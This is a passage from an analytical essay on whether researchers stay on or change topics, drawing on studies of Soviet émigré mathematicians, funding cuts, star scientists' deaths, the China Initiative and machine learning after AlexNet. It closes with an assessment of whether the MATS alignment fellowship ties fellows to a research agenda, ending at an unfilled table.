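In the earlier example, the researcher with ten years left should stay on her topic because she would gain five papers by moving but lose six while she retrained. If AI doubles her output on either topic but retraining takes as long as before, she would gain ten papers by moving and lose twelve, so she should still stay. The tools would change her decision only if they also shortened her retraining by more than a sixth.

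The evidence on what researchers do is mixed. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study, published in January 2026, in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI use favoured established fields over new ideas. This is consistent with AI having so far sped up familiar work more than learning, though established fields may also attract AI users because they have more data. The rise in advanced authors' average pivots between 2022 and 2025, described earlier, points the other way. Neither result shows how much a researcher now loses by changing direction.

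Repeating the pivot study with newer papers might not settle the question either, because the study counts only the most-cited 5% of papers in each field and year as hits. If AI helps experts as much as newcomers, the newcomers' papers will still be cited less, even if catching up took them three months instead of three years.

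## When funding cuts or new competitors push scientists to move

Scientists lose something by changing topic, but they can lose more by staying if their topic becomes much less rewarding. They can then change topic, change job or leave research. Their choices are visible after shocks much larger than a retraction, such as the loss of a major funder or the arrival of many new competitors.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

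More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union after it collapsed, and about a third of them settled in the United States. The emigrants had had little contact with Western mathematicians and had concentrated on different subjects. In the late 1980s, differential equations accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers but only about 5% of American ones. American mathematicians in the fields the Soviets had concentrated on therefore suddenly faced many expert rivals, while those in other fields faced hardly any.

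In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran examined whether the Americans who faced the most competition changed topics. They labelled the ten fields with the largest shares of Soviet papers "Soviet-style", and classified each American mathematician by the field of their first paper, which was probably close to their doctoral topic. Those who first published before 1992 could not have chosen their topics with the newcomers in mind, because hardly anyone expected the borders to open.

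Before the collapse, Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30–35% of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005, that share had risen to about half. Americans who had started in other fields showed no matching shift towards Soviet-style work. After adjusting for experience and for lasting differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimated that moves out of Soviet-style fields had risen by about 12 percentage points relative to moves into them.

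The newcomers probably caused only part of this rise, since mathematicians in other countries also moved away from Soviet-style fields. Those countries received Soviet mathematicians too, but fewer in proportion. Weighted by how much they had published, the newcomers added 3.4% to the supply of mathematicians in the United States and 2.0% elsewhere. The rise in moves was 3.1 points larger in the United States, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the extra 1.4% of supply. The full American influx would then account for

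$$3.4 \times \frac{3.1}{1.4} \approx 7.5$$

percentage points, or rather more than half the rise. This assumes that anything else making these fields less attractive had the same effect everywhere.

Many mathematicians stayed in Soviet-style fields despite the competition. In 2005, those who had started in these fields still wrote about half their papers in them. But the group covers ten fields, so a mathematician who switched from differential equations to probability theory would count as having stayed.

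New mathematicians avoided the crowded fields more than established ones left them. Among Americans who were already publishing before 1992, the share of papers in Soviet-style fields fell only from 33.4% to 31.6%. The share of first papers in those fields fell from 32.0% before 1992 to 25.1% afterwards, and it fell 5.5 points further in the United States than in other countries.

This difference between generations is evidence of path dependence. Both faced the same competition, but new mathematicians had no earlier work to give up by switching topics. If the two generations had similar tastes and abilities, selection alone would have led them to respond in much the same way. The years older mathematicians had spent on their topics therefore probably helped keep them there. However, students may also follow changes in fashion more closely than established researchers, which would produce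 some of the same gap.

### The mathematicians who moved and those who stayed

Mathematicians who moved to a new field went a long time without publishing before their first paper there. For Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field, the gap between their first paper outside those fields and the paper before it averaged 2.3 years before 1992 and 5.1 years after. Consecutive papers within Soviet-style fields were only about nine months apart.

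The longer gap may have arisen because many people were trying to enter the same few fields at once. But some mathematicians may have looked for a new topic because they were already struggling to publish, in which case the gap led to the move. Borjas and Doran could not separate these explanations. Those who first moved after 1992 had also passed up earlier chances to do so, and may have found moving unusually difficult.

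Productive mathematicians and those with secure jobs were less likely to move. Borjas and Doran assumed that anyone with at least ten years' experience in 1992 had tenure, a permanent academic post. For a mathematician who had never published outside Soviet-style fields, they estimated that the arrivals raised the chance that the next paper would be outside them by roughly

$$21.6 - 3.5T - 6.2r$$

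percentage points, relative to similar mathematicians who had started in other fields. Here $T$ is 1 for someone with tenure and 0 for anyone else, and $r$ is the number of papers they published per year before 1992. The increase was about 15 points for an untenured mathematician who published one paper a year, and 6 points for a tenured one who published two. It disappeared for people who published three or four papers a year, who made up about the top 1%. Tenure made no significant difference when Borjas and Doran instead looked at all papers outside the group of fields where a mathematician had started.

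The most productive mathematicians seem to have stayed in their fields because staying was worthwhile, not because switching was hard. When they did enter a new field, they published there sooner than others, so switching was probably easier for them. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians gained the most from having Soviet experts nearby, which made up for the extra competition.

Most of the others did not benefit in this way. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. They were also more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing. The competition therefore led some to change jobs as well as topics. These results combine people who kept their topics with people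 who changed them, so they don't show whether changing topics protected a mathematician's career.

The Soviet mathematicians changed country and employer but mostly kept their topics. Those who settled in the United States published 47% of their papers in Soviet-style fields before they moved and 41% afterward. The figure for established American mathematicians was 31%.

### Losing a funder

Competitors make a topic less rewarding, but a funding cut can remove a scientist's laboratory, staff or salary. Between 1945 and 1970, the US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of university research, and the most important in engineering and the physical sciences. This funding fell by nearly two thirds under political pressure by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

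*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) compares early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 with peers who did not. The funded scientists became more likely to leave universities, and many went to work in industry. Some also became more likely to patent.

The comparison with peers matters because scientists leave universities in any period, and a poor academic job market would have affected both groups. The comparison is less convincing if the military chose to fund scientists whose work was already closer to industry, since they might have left more often even without the cuts.

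The scientists who left universities may still have kept their topics, as the Soviet mathematicians mostly did. An engineer who worked on radar with a military grant might have continued the same work at an electronics company.

The cuts also affected people who had not yet started their careers. Universities produced fewer PhDs, and fewer of those PhDs joined defence companies. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first but declined in the long run. Scientists who moved to industry may have taken existing knowledge with them, while universities trained fewer new scientists. But Gross and colleagues also found that research output fell, which could explain the decline by itself.

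Students and postdocs responded differently from their professors to more recent cuts. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues used grant and tax records from 22 US universities to study researchers in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40%. The cuts reduced the number of papers researchers published by about 15%, but the drop came entirely from faculty. The clearest change among graduate students and postdocs was that they founded fewer high-tech companies. Graduate students and faculty also became more likely to be named as inventors on patents.

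A study of publications alone would therefore miss much of a cut's effect on trainees. They are about to choose their next job, so a cut may change where they go before it much affects what they publish. Babina and colleagues also found that in fields with any private funding, that funding increased after the cuts. A student could stay in the same laboratory but find that a company now paid for the work and had a claim on the results.

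Even a short interruption in funding can end someone's job in a laboratory. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) reports that a funding gap of more than 30 days made laboratory personnel three percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, a 40% increase. Some may have gone abroad to do similar research, and others may have been out of work.

In *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of young US scientists by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), barely half said they were likely to remain in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. But people who say they may leave often don't, especially if they can't find a better job elsewhere.

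### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers may also stay on their first topic because other topics seem to belong to someone else. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the words and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

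After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so for every 100 papers, it lost about two from them and gained nearly eight from others. The overall increase of about 5% was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fall among co-authors doesn't show that they changed topic. Earlier research found that scientists publish less overall after an eminent co-author dies, particularly if the two worked on similar subjects. Some may have lost the ideas, money or contacts they needed to continue.

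The increase came mainly from established scientists who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. People already working there contributed little, though Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors to take over. The outsiders worked on central questions in the subfield but drew on ideas from elsewhere. They did not publish more in total, so the new papers replaced work they would have done on other topics.

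The outsiders' papers were also unusually successful. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. This doesn't contradict the pivot penalty, because Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields, not the outsiders' new papers with their earlier ones.

Outsiders may have stayed out of the stars' subfields because they saw little point in competing with someone so prominent. After the stars died, outsiders' papers increased by about 18% in the subfields of those with above-median NIH funding, but by only 1% in the others. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals.

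Former collaborators may have had more direct control. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers increased by about 14% once the star was gone if few or none of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. There was no sign of an increase where more collaborators sat on panels, although this estimate is imprecise. These differences are correlations, and subfields with well-placed collaborators probably differ in other ways too.

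Established researchers can make it harder for outsiders to move into their topic. A biologist might have the skills to move to a neighbouring subject but stay where she is because she expects that subject's leading laboratory to answer the best questions first. Her training would then explain only part of why she stayed.

### Changing topic or changing job

The loss of military funding pushed scientists out of universities, the deaths of star scientists drew others to new topics, and the arrival of Soviet scientists did both. The effects probably differed partly because each shock took away something different. A mathematician with a permanent post needs little money to start on a new problem and is still paid while learning it, whereas an engineer who has lost the grant that supported her laboratory may need a new job before she can think about a new topic. Some of the difference may also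 come from what the studies tracked, since a study that follows only papers will miss job changes and one that follows only jobs will miss changes of topic.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured both topic changes and departures from research among the same scientists. In 2018, the US Department of Justice launched its China Initiative against suspected economic espionage, which made working with Chinese scientists riskier. The study compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues against 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from other countries.

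Scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than they otherwise would have, and their papers moved further from their earlier work. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the other scientists.

Some apparent changes of topic may only reflect changes of collaborator. Li and colleagues measured distance by the journals scientists cited, and a physicist who stops writing with a Chinese colleague will probably also stop citing some of the papers that colleague relied on. The measure also leaves out people who stopped publishing.

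Scientists who moved further from their earlier topics lost less funding, except in politically sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, where those who moved further lost more. Scientists in these fields may have had to leave them altogether to escape suspicion, which would have made much of their training less useful.

### Whether younger scientists move more easily

Li and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the junior half of their sample moved further from their earlier topics than the senior half, but moving was associated with smaller funding losses only among senior scientists. This may be because senior scientists have longer records to point to when they try to persuade a grant panel that they can succeed in an unfamiliar area.

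However, the "junior" scientists in that study had all already won a grant and had been publishing since at least 2013. The mathematics data include people at the very start of their careers, and they avoided the crowded fields most clearly. But they were choosing a first topic, which is easier than changing topics.

The evidence on military funding compares funded early-career scientists with their peers, not with older scientists, so it doesn't settle the question. Young scientists whose funding ended may have left universities because they were flexible, or because they had no permanent post.

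Few complete beginners entered subfields where a star scientist had died, but this result may understate how much young scientists moved. Azoulay and colleagues could identify only faculty at US medical schools and people with NIH funding. If a student wrote a paper in her supervisor's laboratory and then left academia, the data would show only that the supervisor had entered a new subfield, even if the student had done most of the work.

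## Machine learning researchers after the 2012 deep learning breakthrough

A better method can make researchers' expertise much less valuable, even if their funders and rivals stay the same. This happened after 2012 to many people in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples. Most had relied on fairly traditional statistical methods. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of adjustable calculations, displaced much of that work.

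The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network for recognising photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built it as graduate students in Toronto with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards. The team entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could give five answers per photograph, and AlexNet's five left out the right one 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

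The runner-up used the standard approach, in which researchers chose which features of an image to measure and a fairly simple statistical model used those measurements to classify the images. AlexNet learned its own features from the raw pixels, so skill in designing features suddenly became much less useful. Nobody had entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep networks, the organisers report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

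Few people in the field had expected the breakthrough. Neural networks were decades old, but most researchers thought the networks needed too much computing power to be practical. Like the American mathematicians before the Soviet collapse, people who published before 2012 had mostly chosen their topics without knowing what was coming.

### Persistence, citations and output

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied 5,359 researchers who published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. They followed these researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022.

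Bao and colleagues gave each researcher a persistence score from 0 to 100 for each year. They used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of that year's papers with those of the researcher's earlier papers at the conferences. A large set of papers tends to look different from a small one because of its size, so they compared equal numbers. For a researcher with twelve earlier papers and two new ones, they drew two of the twelve at random, compared them with the new ones, and averaged the results of 1,000 such draws.

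The average score was 41. Unlike the journal-based distance described earlier, this score can fall when a researcher changes only her methods. Someone who used to build face recognition systems with hand-designed features and now builds them with neural networks would count as having moved, although she is still working on the same problem.

Bao and colleagues measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of all papers from the same conference and year, and averaging the ranks of a researcher's papers for that year. They then estimated a model of the form

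$$I_{it} = \beta_1 P_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it} D_t + a_i + g_t + \text{controls}.$$

Here $I_{it}$ is the average citation percentile of researcher $i$ in year $t$, $P_{it}$ is the persistence score, and $D_t$ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term $a_i$ covers everything about a researcher that stays constant, so the estimates come from comparing each researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The term $g_t$ covers everything that affects all researchers equally in a given year. The controls are the researcher's results in the previous year and the number, status and familiarity of their co-authors.

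In the fullest model, $\beta_1$ is −0.002 and $\beta_2$ is −0.177. Before 2013, persistence had almost no relationship with citations. From 2013, ten more points of persistence was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, such as roughly the 48th percentile instead of the 50th. In other versions of the model, the difference was between 1.3 and 2.0 points.

This difference is small compared with how much citation ranks vary. Persistence explained only 0.4% of the variation from year to year in a researcher's rank, and the fullest model explained about 3%. The result also covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, probably because many had papers in just one year and so had no persistence score.

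Researchers also published more papers in their more persistent years. After 2013, ten more points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, up slightly from 0.23 before. With that increase in persistence, someone who would otherwise publish two papers a year at the 50th percentile would publish about 2.3 at the 48th. Bao and colleagues combined output and impact by multiplying the number of papers by their average percentile. This researcher would score about 10% higher on that measure.

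Some of the link between persistence and output may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose a researcher always divides her time equally between two unrelated topics. If she publishes one paper in a year, her average similarity is 50, because a randomly drawn earlier paper will be on the same topic half the time. If she publishes two, the average rises to about 73, because the score compares them as a pair with two earlier papers, and both pairs will often include one paper on each topic. She looks more persistent only because she published more.

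### When the penalty appeared

The citation penalty for persistence did not appear immediately after AlexNet. Bao and colleagues estimated it separately for each year and found almost no change between 2012 and 2015. By 2022, having ten more points of persistence was associated with a citation rank about 2.8 percentile points lower than the same difference was in 2012. There was no clear trend before 2013, which suggests that the relationship was not already changing. But the yearly estimates are noisy, and only 2022 clearly differs from 2012.

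This delay makes it harder to attribute the penalty to old methods. The persistence score compares a researcher's new papers with all of their earlier ones, including those written after 2013. Someone who took up deep learning in 2014 and kept working on the same kind of network could have a high score by 2022, even though she had abandoned the old methods years before. The later penalty may partly reflect people who stayed with early deep learning while the field moved on again.

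### Fashion, departures and other checks

Persistent researchers might receive fewer citations only because their topics were going out of fashion. To check, Bao and colleagues sorted the papers into 30 topics and ranked each paper only against others on the same topic from the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth. But with only 30 topics for all of machine learning, one topic could still include both fashionable and unfashionable work.

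Researchers who stopped publishing at the two conferences could also distort the results. The number of people in the study publishing there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, partly because nobody could join the group after 2012. Those who left had published less and received fewer citations, but once Bao and colleagues accounted for such differences, researchers' earlier persistence did not predict whether they would leave.

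The table shows how the relationship between persistence and citations changed after 2013 in several versions of the analysis. Each figure is the change in citation percentile for ten more points of persistence. The topic and two-year checks also include papers from ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013.

| Version of the analysis | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
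| Fullest model, ICML and NeurIPS only | −1.8 | −2.8 to −0.8 |
| ICLR papers added | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |
| Papers ranked within their topic | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.3 |
| Leavers assumed to continue at their earlier level | −1.9 | −2.7 to −1.1 |
| Leavers assumed to have no impact | +0.5 | −0.4 to +1.5 |
| Impact measured two years later | −0.4 | −1.9 to +1.1 |

The penalty disappears if we assume that everyone who left had no impact afterwards. Bao and colleagues consider this assumption extreme, since the leavers' earlier papers were still cited, though less often than those of people who stayed. The leavers' true impact was probably somewhere in between.

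The uncertainty in the two-year result is more of a problem for judging whether moving helps researchers later. The result is consistent with both no effect and the full penalty, because it could use only about a third of the data, from researchers who published at these conferences in three consecutive years.

Bao and colleagues also compared researchers with one another over the whole decade after 2013. They matched 926 people with above-average persistence to 926 less persistent people with similar earlier records. The persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, and their citation rank was about one percentile point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison tests more directly whether staying near an early topic harms a career, and it provides little evidence of harm.

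### Researchers who moved less

More productive researchers moved less. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher, though how the score works may again explain some of this. Researchers with larger teams and longer-standing collaborators also tended to be more persistent. Previous citations had a much weaker association with persistence, with a rank ten percentile points higher corresponding to a score only 0.15 points higher.

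Bao and colleagues interpret these results as showing who adapted slowly to deep learning. But the estimates combine the years before and after 2013, so they may mostly show who tends to stay with the same research direction in any period. A productive researcher has more to lose by changing direction, whether or not a breakthrough has just occurred.

Researchers who study how computers process language have shown a similar pattern. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 of them through the arrival of large language models. They shifted towards general machine learning conferences, but the share of their papers at specialist language conferences fell by about eight percentage points less among the most-cited quarter than among the least-cited quarter. Most researchers stayed in the same broad subfield during this shift.

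Researchers who change conferences can seem to become more or less successful just because they moved. Jurgens matched papers by the same author and found that those at general machine learning conferences received about 118% more citations than similar ones at language conferences. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking papers within each conference, but they would still lose track of someone who moved to a computer vision or statistics conference and did very well there.

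Some researchers didn't need to move far, because their work before 2013 was already close to deep learning. Bao and colleagues compared researchers just above and just below the middle of the group in how close their earlier work was to deep learning. Those who were closer went on to publish 1.65 papers a year, compared with 1.50 for the others, but their citation ranks were not significantly different. This may be a small case of path dependence, in which an earlier choice of topic became more valuable for reasons few people could foresee. But the closer group may also have had other advantages, such as better programming skills.

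The study provides little evidence about how people choose their first topic, because everyone in it had published by 2012 and had been publishing for more than a decade on average. Nobody assigned the researchers to persist or move, so a researcher may have moved in the years when she had her best ideas. Comparing her with herself in other years does not separate the effect of moving from the effect of having better ideas.

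### Why distant moves can still carry a penalty

The study and the work on the pivot penalty concern very different moves, which may be why their findings seem to contradict each other. Hill and colleagues looked across all of science, where a large pivot could mean going from crime patterns to epidemics, while Bao and colleagues used only papers from two conferences in the same field. A researcher with a very low persistence score had usually moved from one part of machine learning to another, and could still use much of her mathematics and programming.

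They also describe different conditions. Suppose a researcher's old topic is worth 10 to her, a new one is worth 12, and she would lose 5 by switching. She should stay, because the new topic is worth only 2 more. If a breakthrough reduces the value of the old topic to 6, the difference rises to 6, and she should move even though she would still lose 5 by switching. Her first papers on the new topic may still do worse than those of people who already know it, but better than anything she would now write on the old one.

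In more typical conditions, staying close to earlier work usually brings more citations. In biomedicine, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the reward for specialising shrank with experience but did not become a penalty at any career stage they observed. Moving to an attractive new topic does not necessarily avoid the pivot penalty, which also applied to COVID-19 papers, perhaps because researchers' expertise in other subjects was still useful.

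One result doesn't fully fit this explanation. If the pivot penalty applied to machine learning before 2013, persistent researchers should have received more citations then, but Bao and colleagues found almost no relationship between persistence and citations. Their estimate is imprecise, so there may still have been a reward of up to about 0.9 percentile points for ten points of persistence. Alternatively, moves within machine learning may have been too short to carry much of a penalty. In that case, deep learning made short moves worthwhile without making long ones less risky.

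### What to look for in a fast-moving field

Someone deciding whether to leave a topic should therefore ask whether a new topic is growing and also whether her own expertise is losing value. The clearest sign of lost value is a new method that beats the old one on the problems the old one was already used for. AlexNet did this in a contest where specialists in the older methods had been competing for two years, and most entrants switched to deep networks by the next contest.

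The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to whether the field is moving away from it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that papers on large language models at one conference rose from almost none to roughly 445 a year by 2025. Older topics such as correcting grammatical errors kept about the same number of papers, so their share of the conference fell. A researcher in one of these older topics who counted only its papers would have seen no decline. The falling share shows that other people are working on something else, but not that the remaining questions have become less valuable.

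Who will judge the new work also matters. ICML and NeurIPS accepted more and more work on topics popular at ICLR, so researchers who moved towards deep learning could publish where people already knew them. Funders often change more slowly than conferences, and researchers who depend on grants may face a panel that still prefers the old approach.

Whether a researcher should change topics may depend on how much time they have. Researchers published less in the years when they moved further, and the citation advantage of moving took several years to appear. Moving could therefore be a mistake for someone who needs a new job in two years, even if it makes sense for someone with a permanent post.

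## Whether the MATS fellowship ties alignment researchers to an agenda

Alignment researchers work on different agendas. Some study interpretability, some study AI control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it works against its users), and a few study the mathematics of goals and decisions.

The MATS fellowship brings newcomers into alignment research and has offices in Berkeley and London. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In the main programme, fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Each track contains several streams, each with its own agenda and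 one or more mentors.

Applicants choose tracks and then rank the streams they want to join. Mentors rank the applicants they want to work with, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

Many fellows stay much longer than three months. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they work more independently, and about 80% of those who apply get one. In January 2026 MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue, and estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme, which is consistent with three quarters of them staying for another six months. A fellow who takes the longest extension spends about 15 months in the programme, which is closer in length to a short postdoc than to a summer project.

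### How a fellowship could lead to lock-in

The argument that MATS ties researchers to an agenda has four premises:

1. The mentor's agenda determines the fellow's project.
2. The project gives the fellow a first paper in the field, a reference and contacts.
3. The paper, reference and contacts determine the fellow's first job.
4. The job keeps the fellow on the same agenda.

None of these premises requires a fellow to learn a lot in three months. The fellowship would matter because of what follows it, much as a small early lead matters in Arthur's model because later adopters add to it.

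This argument holds for a fellow only if all four premises are true of them. If each premise were true of 70% of fellows, independently of the others, all four would be true of only 24%, though that would still be about 29 people in a cohort of 120.

Even for those 29, the argument is incomplete. If a fellow would have ended up on the same agenda under any mentor, the fellowship didn't put her there. If that agenda is still the best one for her, her career may be path dependent, but she isn't locked in.

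### How fellows get their projects

Mentors usually set the agenda, but how much choice they leave fellows within it varies widely. In one stream, which builds tests of how well AI systems can defend computer networks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. At the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, fellows and mentors choose projects together, and most fellows work on more than one. One biosecurity mentor is open to projects they have never considered.

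Anthropic's stream offers the most variety. Researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they submit their preferences. The projects range from AI control to the welfare of AI systems, so joining this stream hardly commits a fellow to an agenda. The first premise is therefore true of most streams if it refers to a broad agenda, but often false if it refers to a particular topic.

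How fellows get their projects may also affect how they work later, if looking for research questions is a lasting skill, as Mattsson and Shibayama think. A fellow who compares several projects gets more practice at this than one who receives a fixed direction. But a week of comparing projects is very little next to the years the life scientists in their study spent in training.

Fellows also choose which streams to apply to, so many of them probably favoured the agenda before they met the mentor. The best figures on this come from MATS (2026), an online analysis of fellow selection dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author, but it uses the programme's application records and mentors' evaluations. One part, *Stream–applicant matching*, shows how the 108 people who accepted a place in the summer 2026 cohort had ranked the stream they joined.

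| Applicant's ranking of the stream | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on the applicant's list | 18 | 17% |

If the 61% who joined one of their top three streams are still working on that stream's agenda years later, selection could explain much of that. The 24 fellows who joined their fourth choice or lower would be more informative, because their agendas were closer to accidental. But applicants can apply to as many streams as they like, and someone who lists five interpretability streams in a row will work on interpretability whichever of them accepts her.

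Applicants may also have only a weak preference for their first choice, especially if they are new to the field. MATS doesn't require any experience in AI safety, and an applicant may rank one stream above another after reading a paragraph about each. Weak preferences make path dependence more likely. In the example based on Puffert's payoffs, the researcher needed more than twenty units of experience with topic A before it overtook topic B. If A's payoff had started at 9.5 instead of 8, she would have needed just over five.

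### From a project to a job

Some streams are designed to produce a paper. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda describes a stream in which about 32 candidates spend five weeks exploring interpretability online and about eight continue to the main programme. Those eight work in pairs to write an interpretability paper, and all recent fellows have published theirs at a leading machine learning conference. They leave with good evidence that they can do interpretability research but less evidence that they can do other work.

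Fellows across the whole programme are less certain to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers four cohorts between early 2024 and 2025. Of the 179 fellows who had taken an extension, 75% had at least one publication on record, compared with 59% of the 116 who had not. The extension gives fellows more time to finish a paper, but it also requires their mentor's endorsement, so the strongest fellows are more likely to stay.

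In an earlier survey, conducted in 2024, MATS received responses from 72 alumni of its first four cohorts, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about. The second premise therefore seems true of most fellows, but a substantial minority had not published alignment research or had not made useful contacts.

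The evidence on jobs is more mixed. In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, alumni were asked what they had gained from MATS. Of the 106 whose answers MATS analysed, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The summary on the same page suggests instead that contacts and credentials mattered most and that skill came up less often. The counts are a better guide, and they agree with the 2024 survey. When alumni were asked in that survey how MATS had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognise.

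This matters for the third premise because skills are easier to take to another agenda than contacts. A fellow who learned to run experiments on language models can use that skill in interpretability or AI control, whereas her mentor's contacts will mostly work on the mentor's agenda. But the gap between 32 and 30 mentions is tiny, and alumni who are doing well were more likely to answer. According to the same page, nearly everyone in the latest cohort works at both an AI safety organisation and a leading AI company, so its figures on employers are probably wrong.

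Many fellows don't quickly get a job that could tie them to an agenda. MATS followed up the 36 people who took an extension in 2024, and 18 of them replied about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD and three had not found work. Almost all fellows who had described their plans at the end of the extension wanted to join an existing safety organisation, but few ended up where they had planned, though one got a job that "probably only happened because of MATS".

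Most of those fellows were also still unsure about their career direction, including which research agendas were most promising. People who are still unsure about that after seven months or so on a project don't sound very attached to it. But a fellow who doubts her agenda may still take the only job on offer, which is likely to suit her record.

### Whether the job fixes the agenda

Physicists and mathematicians often change topics while keeping the same job, which is evidence against the fourth premise. Alignment researchers may have less freedom. A professor can usually choose what to work on next, but someone hired for a company's interpretability team may have to change teams to work on anything else. Independent researchers, who made up 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey, have no such employer, but they need funding, and funders may prefer applicants to continue work that has already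 produced results.

A doctorate could tie a fellow to a project for longer than a job would. One respondent had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. Another was starting graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun during the fellowship. In cases like these, three months on a topic become several years, which makes the research on doctoral students more relevant.

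The fellowship lasts only three months, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that it causes lock-in. Three months of specialised learning add little to the switching cost, $C$, in the earlier inequality, and some of that learning carries over to other agendas. Agendas within alignment are also fairly close together, so changing agenda is more like the short moves within machine learning than the long ones with the largest pivot penalty.

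References may also carry over from one agenda to another. Alignment is a small field, so an interpretability mentor may already be well known to the people who hire for AI control. If so, a fellow could change agenda and keep most of the benefit of her mentor's reference.

But a fellowship can influence a career even if switching agendas is still easy after three months. The mentors in Eesley and Wang's experiment influenced careers within a single course. If a fellowship similarly affects which job or doctorate comes next, much of the difficulty of switching will build up after the fellowship ends.

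### Staying in the field and staying on the agenda

MATS often reports the share of its alumni who work in AI safety or security. In January 2026 it reported about 80% for alumni who had finished before 2025, and by December 2026 it was reporting 75% for those who had finished before 2026. The share may have fallen only because the later figure includes 2025 alumni, who had had less time to find work.

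These figures are little help in judging whether alumni keep their fellowship agendas, because they count everyone still working in AI safety. That includes an interpretability fellow who now works on AI policy as well as one who still studies the same part of the same kind of network. If 75 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, anywhere from 0 to 75 of them could still be on their fellowship agenda.

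The 2024 survey has the same limitation. It found that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Those 56 people were about 36% of all alumni from the first four cohorts. Because the work of alumni who didn't respond is unknown, the share of all alumni working on alignment at the time could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%. MATS's later figures suggest it was towards the upper end. But neither the surveys nor the follow-up of extension fellows measured whether anyone had kept their first agenda.

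Alumni's comments about what they would have done without MATS suggest that the fellowship can affect the kind of work people do. It may have changed the direction of one person's career, since they wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, and were unsure whether this was a good thing. Another would have spent more time learning to code, but thought they would have done some work on agent foundations (the theory of what goals and agency are) anyway, so the fellowship mostly changed the timing.

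### Six alumni

Biographies on MATS's website show what six fellows did in the programme and what they did later. Six cases can't show how common any path is, and MATS chose these for its home page, where someone who had left the field in frustration would be unlikely to appear.

| Fellow | Mentor | Work during or soon after the fellowship | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
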